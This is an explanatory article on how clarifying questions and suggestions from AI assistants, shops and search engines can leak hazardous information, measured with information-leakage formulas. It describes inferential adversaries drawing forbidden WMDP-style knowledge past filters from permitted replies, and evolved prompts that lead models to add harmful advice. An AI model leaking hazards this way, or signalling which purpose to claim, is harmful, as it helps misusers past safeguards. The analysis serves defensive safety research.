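# Clarifying questions that give away hazardous information or capability

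## How a question can give something away

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks, before or instead of answering, to find out what the user means or wants the answer for. The user may learn from the question itself what the assistant should have withheld, even though asking seems like a safe middle course between answering an unclear request and declining it. The problem is older than AI, and anyone who answers enquiries at a desk can run into it.

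Suppose a visitor to a town library asks for material on an old mill, and the librarian replies, "Would you like the newspaper cuttings or the owner's private letters?" The visitor did not know that any letters survived, but now knows to ask for them, before the librarian has fetched anything. This kind of leak is *naming an option*, in which the question mentions a possibility the user had not thought of.

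If the visitor had come because of a rumour about the letters, the same words would have shown that the rumour was true. This is *confirming a guess*, where the question, or the fact that someone asks it, shows that something the user suspected is true. This can happen even if the librarian doesn't mention letters. If staff ask about a visitor's plans only when a collection holds restricted papers, a regular visitor who is asked can work out that such papers exist.

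Suppose the librarian instead asks, "Is this for family history? We can bring out the letters for that." A visitor with some other plan now knows to say yes. This is *naming the accepted purpose*, where the user learns from the question what to claim in order to get help.

Old letters about a mill are unlikely to hurt anyone, but the stakes are higher when the person asking is a misuser, someone who wants help to cause harm, whether or not they say so. An assistant often cannot tell whether someone is a misuser. The answer to a dual-use request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the wording of the request doesn't show which. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is OpenAI's paper on safe completion, which means training a model to give the most useful answer that safety policy allows, whatever the model guesses about intent. The paper grades users' intent as definitely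 benign, unclear or definitely malicious. One of its examples of unclear intent is a user who wants code to get back into their own account, when the same code could open other people's accounts.

An assistant may refuse such a request, with or without giving a reason or offering an alternative. Refusing a request that is actually harmless is called over-refusal. The opposite mistake is helping a misuser, and developers look for it by red-teaming, which means testing the assistant with simulated attackers.

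### Why pointing can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards first by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics, because knowing that something can be done may be all the guidance a capable person needs. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, and a signaling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. An evocation hazard comes from a way of presenting information that sets off a harmful state of mind.

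The sixth mode, the attention hazard, bears most directly on clarifying questions. Bostrom argued that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the one that would work best. Anyone who singles out a few potent possibilities shortens that search, even if all of them are already in print. It follows, he noted, that the better defenders focus their discussions on their worst weaknesses, the more useful those discussions become to an attacker. Similarly, a well-informed assistant that answers a vague request by offering the two or three most likely readings has done some of the sorting for a person who intends harm. The fact that the information is already public is therefore an incomplete defence of a question that names a dangerous option.

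In his remarks on secrecy, Bostrom describes an effect similar to confirming a guess. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An assistant that becomes cautious only when one particular word comes up gives the same sort of hint.

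A question that names the purpose the assistant would accept fits his six modes less well, because the user learns about the assistant's own rules, not the outside world. The nearest match is the enemy hazard in his second classification, which sorts hazards by effect. In an enemy hazard, an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information, and he mentioned a burglar who knows when the householder will be back.

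Bostrom left open how common or serious any of these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. For clarifying questions, these are the main unknowns, since a person who has learned the name of a dangerous option may still be far from able to carry it out. Rules for grading AI systems differ on how much a question may reveal. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) counts a clarifying question as an appropriate reply to a request of ambiguous intent. Harmful content overrides that mark, but the examples given are operational instructions and specific exploits, so a question that only named a dangerous option would probably pass. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle people looking for information, is stricter. It fails a reply that leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal", and one way to fail is to name specifics precisely enough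 to narrow the search considerably. This is close to a grading rule for Bostrom's attention hazard, but graders must still decide what "measurably" means, and quantifying it takes further work.

### Why assistants should ask at all

If questions can leak, an assistant might do better never to ask. The trouble is that both alternatives fail people.

A guess at the user's meaning can be wrong. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of a user who asks who won the US Open. The assistant names Novak Djokovic, but the user meant the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won. When they gave GPT-3, now an old model, a clarifying question and its answer, the model's score on trivia questions rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The rise was larger, from 22.7% to 40.8%, when they weighted rare readings of each question the same as common ones. Another system had written those clarifications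 with access to the possible readings, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to the gains to expect in practice.

Zhang and Choi argue that an assistant should ask a clarifying question when its answer would probably be wrong without clarification and right with it. Not every ambiguity deserves a question, since someone who says "She's from Boston" hardly ever means Boston, Georgia, and a user in a hurry may prefer a good guess. Nor should a model ask because it lacks a fact, since the user's reply won't supply it.

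Refusal fails a different group, honest users whose requests sound risky. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States (32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals) and interviewed 16 of them. One user had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. This left him feeling watched and unsure whose side the system was on. Several of those interviewed wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before shutting down the conversation. Only 13 of the 32 users had met such a refusal, and the sample is too small to show how common they are, but it does show that a refusal can make someone who meant no harm feel distrusted.

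One of the professionals was shown a case in which a chatbot had refused to say where to find an illegal drug. She understood the refusal, but said that in a clinical encounter she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The person might be an addict, or might have a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent. She doubted that a language model could work out such reasons.

### Models seldom ask

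Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can spot an ambiguous question go on to ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a collection in which annotators had marked whether each question allows more than one reading, and 575 of those drawn did. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films had different actresses. They tested six models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. The models answered the questions in one setting and judged whether each was ambiguous in the other. A separate model then read the answers and marked any that contained a clarifying question, even if they also answered the original question.

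When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 flagged 15%. When the task was simply to answer those same questions, the ten models asked a clarifying question in 0.2% to 4.9% of their replies. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The highest rate, 4.9%, fell to 2.4% for that model.

The "knowing" half of this result is weaker than the title suggests. The nine models that flagged most of the ambiguous questions also flagged between 30% and 68% of the clear ones. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones, and one of the Qwen models flagged 70% and 68%, barely better than flagging at random. The model that asked for clarification most often did so slightly more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The "not showing" half holds up, since the models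 rarely asked at all. Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages asking, because human raters reward replies that look useful and a question looks less useful than an answer, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

Newer models ask more questions when they work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 office tasks with some of the instructions missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LHAW* (2026), the source of those tasks, found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. The most common fault across models was the compound question, which combines several questions in one. On sensitive subjects, compound questions are also the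 most likely to show the user extra options.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks in 20,160 runs, with each task given once in full and six times with something vague or missing. The agents asked least about permission, which is the gap closest to the ones that matter for safety. They asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in 4.9% when the missing piece was a limit on what they were permitted to do. They finished 77.5% of the runs with a missing limit and stayed within the unstated limits in 4.7%. The software that ran the agents also made a large difference. Under one of the four programs, the average rate of asking was 26.6%, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% under the others.

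All of these were ordinary tasks and trivia. There is less evidence about requests that touch on danger, partly because standard safety tests often record a clarifying question as a refusal, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They counted clarifying questions separately across 2.4 million replies from 13 models, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). A prompt that told models to clear up ambiguity before answering raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%.

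Even the lower figure is many times what Su and Cardie saw. The benchmarks were different, consisting of harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and conflicting instructions, and some of the gap may be real. Some of it may also come from the labelling. A small model sorted the replies without seeing the requests, and in a check of 105 replies, one human rater agreed with the final labels on 68.6%. It is safer to conclude that a line of instruction can make models ask noticeably more questions. They may not ask about the right things, though. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Developers who want more clarifying questions will probably have to train models to ask them, and each added question is another opportunity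 for a leak.

### Asking what, and asking what for

Clarifying questions can ask about content or purpose, and the two kinds give away information differently. A question about content asks which thing the user means. Because the assistant has to put possible meanings into words, it typically gives away information by naming an option or confirming a guess. A question about purpose asks what the answer is for. It need not mention anything the user hasn't mentioned, but it can name the purpose that would be accepted. It can also partly confirm a guess, since a user who suspected that the subject was restricted now has some evidence.

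Librarians have studied both kinds of question for decades in work on the reference interview, the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a reader needs. They mainly distinguish between open and closed questions. Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, cite a definition in which open questions let people reply in their own words, while closed questions limit them to a "narrow range of choices". A teaching guide from Le Moyne College Library gives "Do you need this for a school report?" as an example of a closed question. In a library, the concern is that the librarian will guess wrong and waste time, but a misuser could also claim the purpose the question suggests. Radford and Connaway's example "How are you hoping to use this information?" doesn't suggest a purpose.

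Closed questions come naturally. In *Questions in Reference Interviews*, White classified 610 questions from librarians' conversations with clients before database searches. About half were verification questions, in which one person asks the other to confirm something. In *Neutral Questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) urged librarians to ask instead about the situation behind a query and how the reader expects to use the answer. An assistant could follow that advice almost unchanged.

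Other library advice works badly for AI assistants. Librarians often hear that they should not ask "Why do you want this information?", because people may take offence. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* attributes this problem to the ambiguity of "why" and recommends asking neutral questions and giving the patron some context for the question. This is courteous at a library desk, but an assistant that explains its question by saying which uses it can help with reveals which purposes it will accept.

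Open questions have a drawback too. If the librarian had asked only, "What would you like to find out about the mill?", the question would have revealed nothing about the letters. But an honest visitor who would have loved to read them might have gone home with just the newspaper cuttings, unaware that there was anything else to ask for.

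## Measuring how much a reply reveals

If a grading rule fails any reply that brings a harmful actor measurably closer to a goal, it needs a way to measure closeness. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, is how much an exchange raises a person's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question. They designed it for an AI system's answers, but the same calculation applies to clarifying questions, which can also change what a reader believes.

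### Learning from permitted replies

Most safety tests look for forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues call the opponent in such a test a *security adversary*, someone who wants to force the model to produce a particular kind of text, often by jailbreaking it (writing a prompt that gets round its safety training). The test classes each output as forbidden or not, and a model counts as secure if no prompt produces forbidden text.

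An *inferential adversary* wants knowledge, in whatever words, and infers it from replies that the rules allow. A security adversary might badger a librarian into saying where the mill owner's letters are, while an inferential adversary might work it out from an innocent remark about the damp in the cellar, without the librarian breaking any rule. The inferential adversary's success is a matter of degree, because a remark can make a guess slightly better without settling it.

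Clarifying questions are rarely forbidden text, so a test built around security adversaries would pass nearly all of them. Glukhov and colleagues compare this oversight to an early mistake in data privacy. People who released datasets used to remove names and assume that nobody could be identified, but the remaining details could often identify someone when combined.

### The formula

Take a forbidden question with one correct answer. Let p(before) be the person's belief in that answer before the exchange, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(after) their belief afterwards. Then

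impermissible information leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

The ratio inside the brackets is the factor by which the exchange multiplied the person's belief. The logarithm turns factors into amounts that can be added. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so doubling a belief counts as one bit before any weighting. If the belief hasn't changed, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and nothing has leaked.

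The p(after) in front is a weight that makes an increase count more when the person ends up surer of the answer. Without it, raising a belief from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold increases worth about 3.2 bits. But someone at 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer, while someone at 0.9 is close to sure. With the weight, the two increases come to about 0.03 and 2.9 bits.

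### Four boxes

Suppose a library keeps four sealed boxes from the old mill. One holds the owner's letters, and the library has promised the family not to say which. A visitor who knows only this thinks each box is equally likely to hold the letters, so their belief in the right box starts at 0.25. The visitor asks to see "the mill box". Two of the boxes are in fact empty, so the librarian asks, "Do you mean the green one or the black one?" The visitor concludes that the letters are in one of those two, and their belief in the right box rises to 0.5. The leakage is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25), which is 0.5 bits.

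| What the librarian says | Belief in the right box afterwards | Impermissible information leakage | Fall in the visitor's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would you like to find out?" | 0.25 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "The green one or the black one?" | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Names the right box | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Names a wrong box, and the visitor believes it | 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

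The last column uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Four equally likely boxes have an entropy of 2 bits and two have 1 bit, so by this measure the librarian's question reveals half of the secret. By the formula of Glukhov and colleagues, it reveals a quarter. A designer who caps leaks at a quarter of the full answer would therefore allow the question under that formula but forbid it under entropy.

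All these figures also depend on how the visitor interprets the question. If the librarian names the green and black boxes to everyone out of habit, a visitor who knows this learns nothing. A question leaks information when its wording depends on what the boxes contain. This is a serious problem when an assistant draws its questions from confidential records.

The formula gives an odd result when more than one answer would work. Glukhov and colleagues' general version adds up the leakage over every forbidden answer. Suppose both the green and the black box hold letters and the visitor would accept either. The question now leaks 0.5 bits for each box, or 1 bit in all, while a reply that names just the green box leaks 2 bits. Yet the visitor is certain to succeed in both cases. The question is as useful as a full answer to someone who needs only one workable option, but the formula gives it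 half the score.

### Why not simply measure uncertainty?

Entropy's second weakness appears when the person starts with a wrong belief. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss an example that fits three boxes. The visitor is 7/8 sure that the letters are in the first box and gives the others 1/16 each. A remark then rules out the first box, which raises the visitor's uncertainty from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. Subtracting the later uncertainty from the earlier gives a negative leak of about a third of a bit, even though the remark corrected a wrong belief. If the letters are in the second box, the visitor's belief in it has risen from 1/16 to 1/2, and impermissible information leakage is 1.5 bits.

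Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to using the attacker's beliefs both to guide the attacker's guess and to judge how good that guess is. They propose judging the guess against the closest available approximation of the truth. Glukhov and colleagues do something similar by scoring belief in the answer known to be correct.

They also had a reason to avoid mutual information, which measures how much a reply tells someone about a question on average, whichever answer it points to. By that standard a reply that leaves a misuser confident in a harmless wrong answer is a failure of the defence. For safety it's an acceptable outcome, as in the last row of the table. (A library would have other reasons not to lie to its visitors.)

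*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses mutual information to calculate the minimum number of messages an attacker needs to reach a given error rate. That minimum is the logarithm of 1 over the error rate, divided by the bits leaked per message. If each message leaks half a bit, an error rate of 1% takes at least 14 messages. Halving the leak roughly doubles the minimum to 27, and each extra message gives a system that monitors whole conversations another chance to detect the attack.

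### The three leaks on this scale

The formula treats the three ways in which a clarifying question can leak very differently.

A question that names an option scores high on this measure. Suppose a person gave a possibility one chance in a thousand, and a question that mentions it raises their belief to 0.5. The leakage is about 4.5 bits, more than twice what the visitor with four boxes got from a full answer. This agrees with Bostrom's view that singling out a potent possibility can be harmful even when it is already in print. If the person had never thought of the option, p(before) is zero and the leakage is infinite, so anyone using the formula has to choose a small starting value, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

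A reply that confirms a guess scores low. Someone who goes from 90% sure to certain gains only 0.15 bits. That seems too low when people hold back until they are sure. For example, a burglar who is fairly confident that a house is empty may still want confirmation before breaking a window.

A clarifying question that names a purpose the assistant would accept scores zero when it is asked, because the user has learned nothing about the forbidden answer. The leak occurs only if the user then claims that purpose and the assistant believes it, so the exchange has to be scored as a whole. Alternatively, one could treat the assistant's rules as the secret. Kaneko and Baldwin's framework allows this, since the hidden fact can be what makes a model refuse or comply.

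### What the experiment tested

To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues had a small model play the adversary and a larger one play the assistant, with filters screening both incoming messages and outgoing replies. The test used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Multiple choice suits the formula because each question has one right answer, and the researchers could measure the small model's belief in that answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options before and after the exchange. They left out questions where the model already assigned nearly all the probability to one option.

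The conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), raised the number of questions from 99 to 744 and used more models on both sides. In both versions, the small model ended up assigning more probability to the right answers, although the filters would have blocked every test question if it had asked them directly.

The result supports the general claim that permitted replies can together convey forbidden knowledge. It is weaker evidence about clarifying questions, because the experiment measured what the small model learned from the whole exchange, and a clarifying question usually contains far less information than an answer.

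### Putting a cap on the leak

Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence called *information censorship*, which guarantees that expected leakage, averaged over the replies the system might give, stays at or below a chosen limit, ε. The guarantee has to hold for every starting belief the designer thinks an adversary might have and every set of messages the adversary might send.

They show how a system could meet such a limit with *randomised response*, a method from surveys on sensitive subjects, where some randomness in the answers protects the people who give them. The system passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. To find t, the designer divides the limit ε by the largest leak any single reply could cause. If a full answer leaks 2 bits and the limit is 0.5, then t is 0.25 and the user gets a real reply one time in four.

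Randomised response leaks 0.5 bits on average, the same as the librarian's question about the green and black boxes. After the question, every visitor has an even chance of picking the right box. Under randomised response, a quarter of visitors learn the answer and the rest still guess at one in four, so the overall chance is about 44%. Two policies with the same average leakage can therefore help misusers to different degrees. For a secret that does great damage in any hands, a policy that reveals everything to one person in four may be the worse of the two, even though fewer people succeed.

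Repeated questions can also push total leakage above the cap. If the visitor can ask four times and the system makes a fresh random choice each time, the visitor has a 68% chance of getting the full answer at least once, and the expected leakage is about 1.4 bits. Glukhov and colleagues prove that leakage over several exchanges is at most ε times the number of exchanges, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. With no such dependence, a designer who wanted to keep ten exchanges under 0.5 bits in total would have to limit each to 0.05 bits, and the system would then give a real reply only one time in forty.

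The proof assumes that the safe replies leak nothing, which is true of a blank sent at random but not of refusals in general. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) ran tests in which a protected value was already in the model's working text. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials with an adversary, and in 27 of those 52, the model quoted it while refusing. Three of the nine set-ups never leaked, so the fault is avoidable. A model's harmless replies can also carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it, as *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found.

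An open clarifying question might be a better safe reply than a blank one. "What would you like to find out?" leaves belief in the right box at 0.25, so it meets the condition in the proof, and an honest visitor can answer it.

### Why a cap costs honest users something

With randomised response, if honest users get a real reply one time in four and blanks are worthless to them, they keep a quarter of the benefit. The conference version also proves a result for every way of enforcing the cap. It assumes that honest users, too, want to learn something, and measures their benefit in bits.

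The argument runs as follows. Whatever a reply tells an honest user about their question cannot exceed what it tells a reader about the forbidden question, plus what it tells about the honest question to someone who already knows the forbidden answer. The first amount splits into information that favours forbidden answers, which the cap holds to ε, and information that favours permitted ones. The second amount cannot be larger than the uncertainty that was there to remove. An honest user's benefit is therefore at most the sum of

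- ε,
- the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who had settled the forbidden one, and
- what the reply reveals in favour of permitted answers.

If the honest user needs the fact that the designer wants to hide, the middle item is zero, and a small ε allows little information beyond what points to permitted answers. If the honest user wants something unrelated, the middle item is large and the cap may not reduce what they can learn. The sum applies to every forbidden question on the designer's list, so the question closest to the user's interest sets the limit. Glukhov and colleagues say that a proper defence will "inevitably" leave honest users worse off. The theorem shows this for people whose needs overlap with the forbidden knowledge, such as a locksmith asking about locks, but not for most other users.

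Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from game theory in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They model an AI that advises a defender and an attacker in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI can't tell who is asking, so both sides can get the same advice. They prove that if the AI always tells the defender enough to find the best strategy, the attacker can always find his own, because knowing one side's best strategy makes the other's much easier to compute. The result assumes that the attacker can work out anything the defender can. Mattsson and colleagues chose pure conflict because it lets them define help and harm exactly, but they acknowledge that most real interactions aren't purely adversarial.

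In one example, treasure lies in one of two places, and two players, one of them the defender, each pick one to search. A sole finder takes it all, and otherwise they share it. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If advice reveals the place only to the defender, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If both players learn the place, it returns to half, so the advice helps neither player.

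They also prove, more encouragingly, that in some games a partial disclosure can help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker at all, which a full disclosure can't do. So each bit doesn't always help both sides equally, and a well-chosen question or partial answer may do better than either a full answer or silence. The proof shows that such games exist, but not how to find the right partial answer to a real request. Asking about purpose is an attempt to get around the theorem by finding out which side is asking, and it works only as well as the answer can be trusted.

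Current systems probably have room to improve before they hit these limits. *SNEAK* (2026) tests models in a harmless word game, where a model must write a message that helps an ally identify a secret word without revealing it to an opponent. Messages that named only the general category leaked less and helped the ally less, much as open questions do at a reference desk. The models tested helped their allies a good deal but also leaked substantially, and none consistently helped a lot while leaking little. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports a training method that marks hazardous knowledge as hazardous but leaves it in the model. It gave better combinations of safety and usefulness than the refusal training and knowledge removal it was compared with, which suggests that those methods had not reached the limit.

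### Where the measure runs short

To use the formula, a tester has to know the correct answer and what the person believed beforehand. A multiple-choice quiz supplies the answer, but most real requests have no fixed list of options. *GuessingGame* (2025) offers two ways to estimate the information gained from open-ended questions. In one, a model judges which concepts have become more likely after each question and answer, and the researchers calculate how much the whole set of beliefs has changed. The other uses a database of general knowledge to rule out candidates that don't fit the answer. Both measure what the questioner learns from the reply. To score a clarifying question, a tester would instead have to track what the person being asked learns from the question.

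Prior belief is harder to measure. Researchers can't observe what a user already believes, so they use a model in the user's place, and the choice of model affects the score. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary models started from different beliefs, which makes their results hard to compare. Asking a weak model for a probability may not help. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many responses. For the best models, the stated probability was over 90% as good as the inferred belief at predicting what the model would do, but for weak models it was much worse. The adversary in a leakage test is usually a weak model, since a strong one would have less to learn. Glukhov and colleagues read probabilities directly from the model instead of asking for them, so the finding doesn't carry over exactly, but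 it's a reason to be cautious in interpreting their probabilities.

The quiz is out of date. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology part of WMDP. A person using a model that already gives the right answer a probability of 86% can gain at most 0.2 bits from anyone else. Some of the high scores may not reflect knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all picked the right answer to 405 of the biology questions (32%) without seeing the question. If they had guessed independently among four options, all three would have been right about 1.6% of the time.

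In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) accept that inferential adversaries are a real threat but object to testing for them with WMDP questions. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of these questions without refusing, so an adversary could have asked them directly. Glukhov and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem and kept only questions that their filters flagged, but they also note that subject experts didn't consider the questions explicitly dangerous. Brown and colleagues also found that, across ten models, scores on the biology questions had almost no relation to general ability in biology (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was 0.94 for a harder set, which they made by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions and then filtering the results automatically.

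They also measure harm differently, as the share of harmful tasks a person can complete with the strong model's help minus the share a weak model without safeguards could complete alone. This measure needs no estimate of belief and is easier to explain to a policymaker, but it is coarser. If a clarifying question raises a person's belief in the right answer from 0.05 to 0.45 while their belief in a wrong answer stays at 0.5, the person still picks the wrong one and the measure shows no change. Since clarifying questions mostly cause small shifts of this kind, counting completed tasks would miss many of their leaks, though it would also ignore leaks too small to help anyone.

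Even a perfect estimate of what a person believes wouldn't show what they can do with the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that its WMDP chemistry scores reflect forced-choice knowledge and don't directly establish a capability for misuse. Two trials with novices in biology suggest that the gap between knowledge and capability depends on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models reached over 17% accuracy on written and computer tasks, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested novices in a real laboratory, access made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, and those who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful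 than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle the equipment teaches things that text doesn't. A leak of one bit therefore probably matters more when the misuser can do the rest of the work on a computer.

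## Suggestions that name what the user did not ask for

Online shops and search engines made suggestions long before chatbots did, and their record shows how naming an option can affect people outside a quiz. A suggestion beside a product or under a search box works much like a clarifying question. The system predicts what the person might want and offers it in words for them to click.

### Shops and search boxes

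In September 2017, days after a home-made bomb went off on the London Underground, Channel 4 News reported in *Potentially deadly bomb ingredients are ‘frequently bought together’ on Amazon* (2017) that Amazon's "Frequently bought together" feature suggested other items to people viewing certain chemicals. Some of the combinations could make explosives. Amazon said it was reviewing its site, according to Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017). The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company also said it sold only products that complied with UK law and would help the police if needed.

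Techdirt's *British News Channel Touts Amazon Bomb Materials Moral Panic* (2017) objected that purchases by hobbyists and school laboratories explained the pairings. That may well be right, and it would clear Amazon's customers of suspicion. It would also make the pairings poor evidence that anyone had used the items to do harm. But someone who meant harm and already had half the list could still have found the rest on the page.

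Halverson (2026), in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*, counted at least ten lawsuits against Amazon since 2022 over one product that people had used to end their lives. Two of the suits, brought by families over the deaths of four people aged 17 to 27, reached the Washington Supreme Court. The families alleged that when people viewed the product, Amazon recommended other products that would assist a suicide, and that when someone typed its name into the search box, Amazon suggested a search that added the word "suicide". If so, a person looking it up for a laboratory would have learned of a use they had not asked about.

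Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the claims, arguing that a suicide breaks the causal link between a sale and a death. Writing for the majority in *Scott v. Amazon.com*, Justice Whitener (2026) rejected that argument on 19 February. The court held that Amazon owes buyers reasonable care and that a jury must decide whether the deaths were foreseeable. Courts assume the allegations are true at this stage, so the ruling did not establish that the suggestions appeared as the families say, or that they influenced any of the four.

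On 12 March the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a similar suit. It rejected Amazon's argument that a seller is liable only if the product is defective, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Litigate Case Over Teen Suicide Substance Sales* (2026). This matters for suggestions because a product with no defect can still reach people in a harmful way. The case now moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, according to *In McCarthy v. Amazon, Ninth Circuit Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuits Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC had argued in a brief that Amazon collects too much data on its customers to claim it didn't know what vulnerable ones were looking for.

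Justice González, in a separate opinion in the Washington case, wrote that "algorithms are not neutral" and saw no difference between recommending these products together online and putting them together on a shelf. A flat ban on naming such uses would be a mistake, though, because it would also block warnings. The families also accused Amazon of deleting reviews in which bereaved relatives warned about the same use that the search suggestion had allegedly named.

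Search suggestions can expose people, too. UK law gives victims of sexual offences anonymity for life. Mayhew (2018) reported in *Google 'autocomplete' and 'related search' functions reveal identities of sex offence victims* that when *The Times* searched Google for the names of convicted and alleged attackers in May 2018, Google suggested the names of the women in their cases. Searching for a victim's name could reveal the attacker in the same way. According to Gizmodo, the reporters used several unlinked computers so that their earlier searches would not affect the results. In one case they needed only the defendant's name and a common search term, and in another the related searches gave a name and a home town.

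Woollacott (2018), in *Google Under Fire For Revealing Rape Victims' Names*, explained that Google's search suggestions come from earlier searches, so if enough people who know a victim's name search for it, Google suggests it to people who don't. The suggestion gives a stranger only a possible name, but it comes close to confirming the guess of a neighbour who already suspects someone. A false rumour could produce the same suggestion if enough people searched for it.

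### Chatbots that add more than the task needs

A chatbot can volunteer an option without any record of what other people bought or searched for. In *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a reply to a well-meaning user a *secondary risk* if the request is harmless and the reply does what the user asked but is still harmful. The definition excludes jailbreaks and invented answers that fail the task.

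They describe two forms. In an *excessive response*, the model completes the task and then adds something harmful. For example, it correctly tells a user how to free up disk space, then advises deleting files, which could cause data loss. In *speculative advice*, the model guesses at an unstated wish and acts on it, as when a user asks how to earn more and the model recommends a dangerous way to do it. Speculative advice is more like a clarifying question that names an option the user did not ask for.

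Chen and colleagues trace both forms to training, which they describe as maximising roughly this sum:

task score + λ × helpfulness score − μ × safety penalty − β × distance from the original model

The Greek letters are weights. Suppose a short reply and a longer one both complete the task and get the same safety penalty, but the longer one scores higher on helpfulness. The longer reply then leads by λ times the difference in helpfulness. In the standard solution to this kind of problem, training multiplies the odds of the longer reply over the shorter one by e^(lead/β). A lead of β multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a lead of 3β multiplies them by 20. So a small blind spot in the safety score can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues prove only that harmful additions keep a probability above zero. That is true of almost anything a language model could write, so their case depends on the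 experiments.

The researchers built a benchmark of 650 harmless instructions in eight risk categories, each paired with a harmful reply it might draw out. Language models wrote and filtered the pairs. Three people then checked 200 of them and found that 93.5% met the criteria. The tests covered 16 models, including some that handle images, all of them now well behind the best. The researchers compared randomly sampled prompts with prompts evolved to draw out harmful replies. To evolve a prompt, a search program repeatedly reworded it, kept the versions that drew riskier replies, and penalised any that looked unnatural or spoiled the task.

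| Model | Excessive response, random prompts | Excessive response, evolved prompts | Speculative advice, random prompts | Speculative advice, evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 13.2% | 58.4% | 10.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 67.5% | 15.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.5% | 75.8% | 23.8% | 67.5% |

Claude 3.7 had the lowest rates of excessive response of the nine text models, and Gemma 2 27B had the highest. Human raters gave similar figures. Limiting replies to 128 tokens (about a hundred words) barely changed the rates, so the harm does not come simply from long answers.

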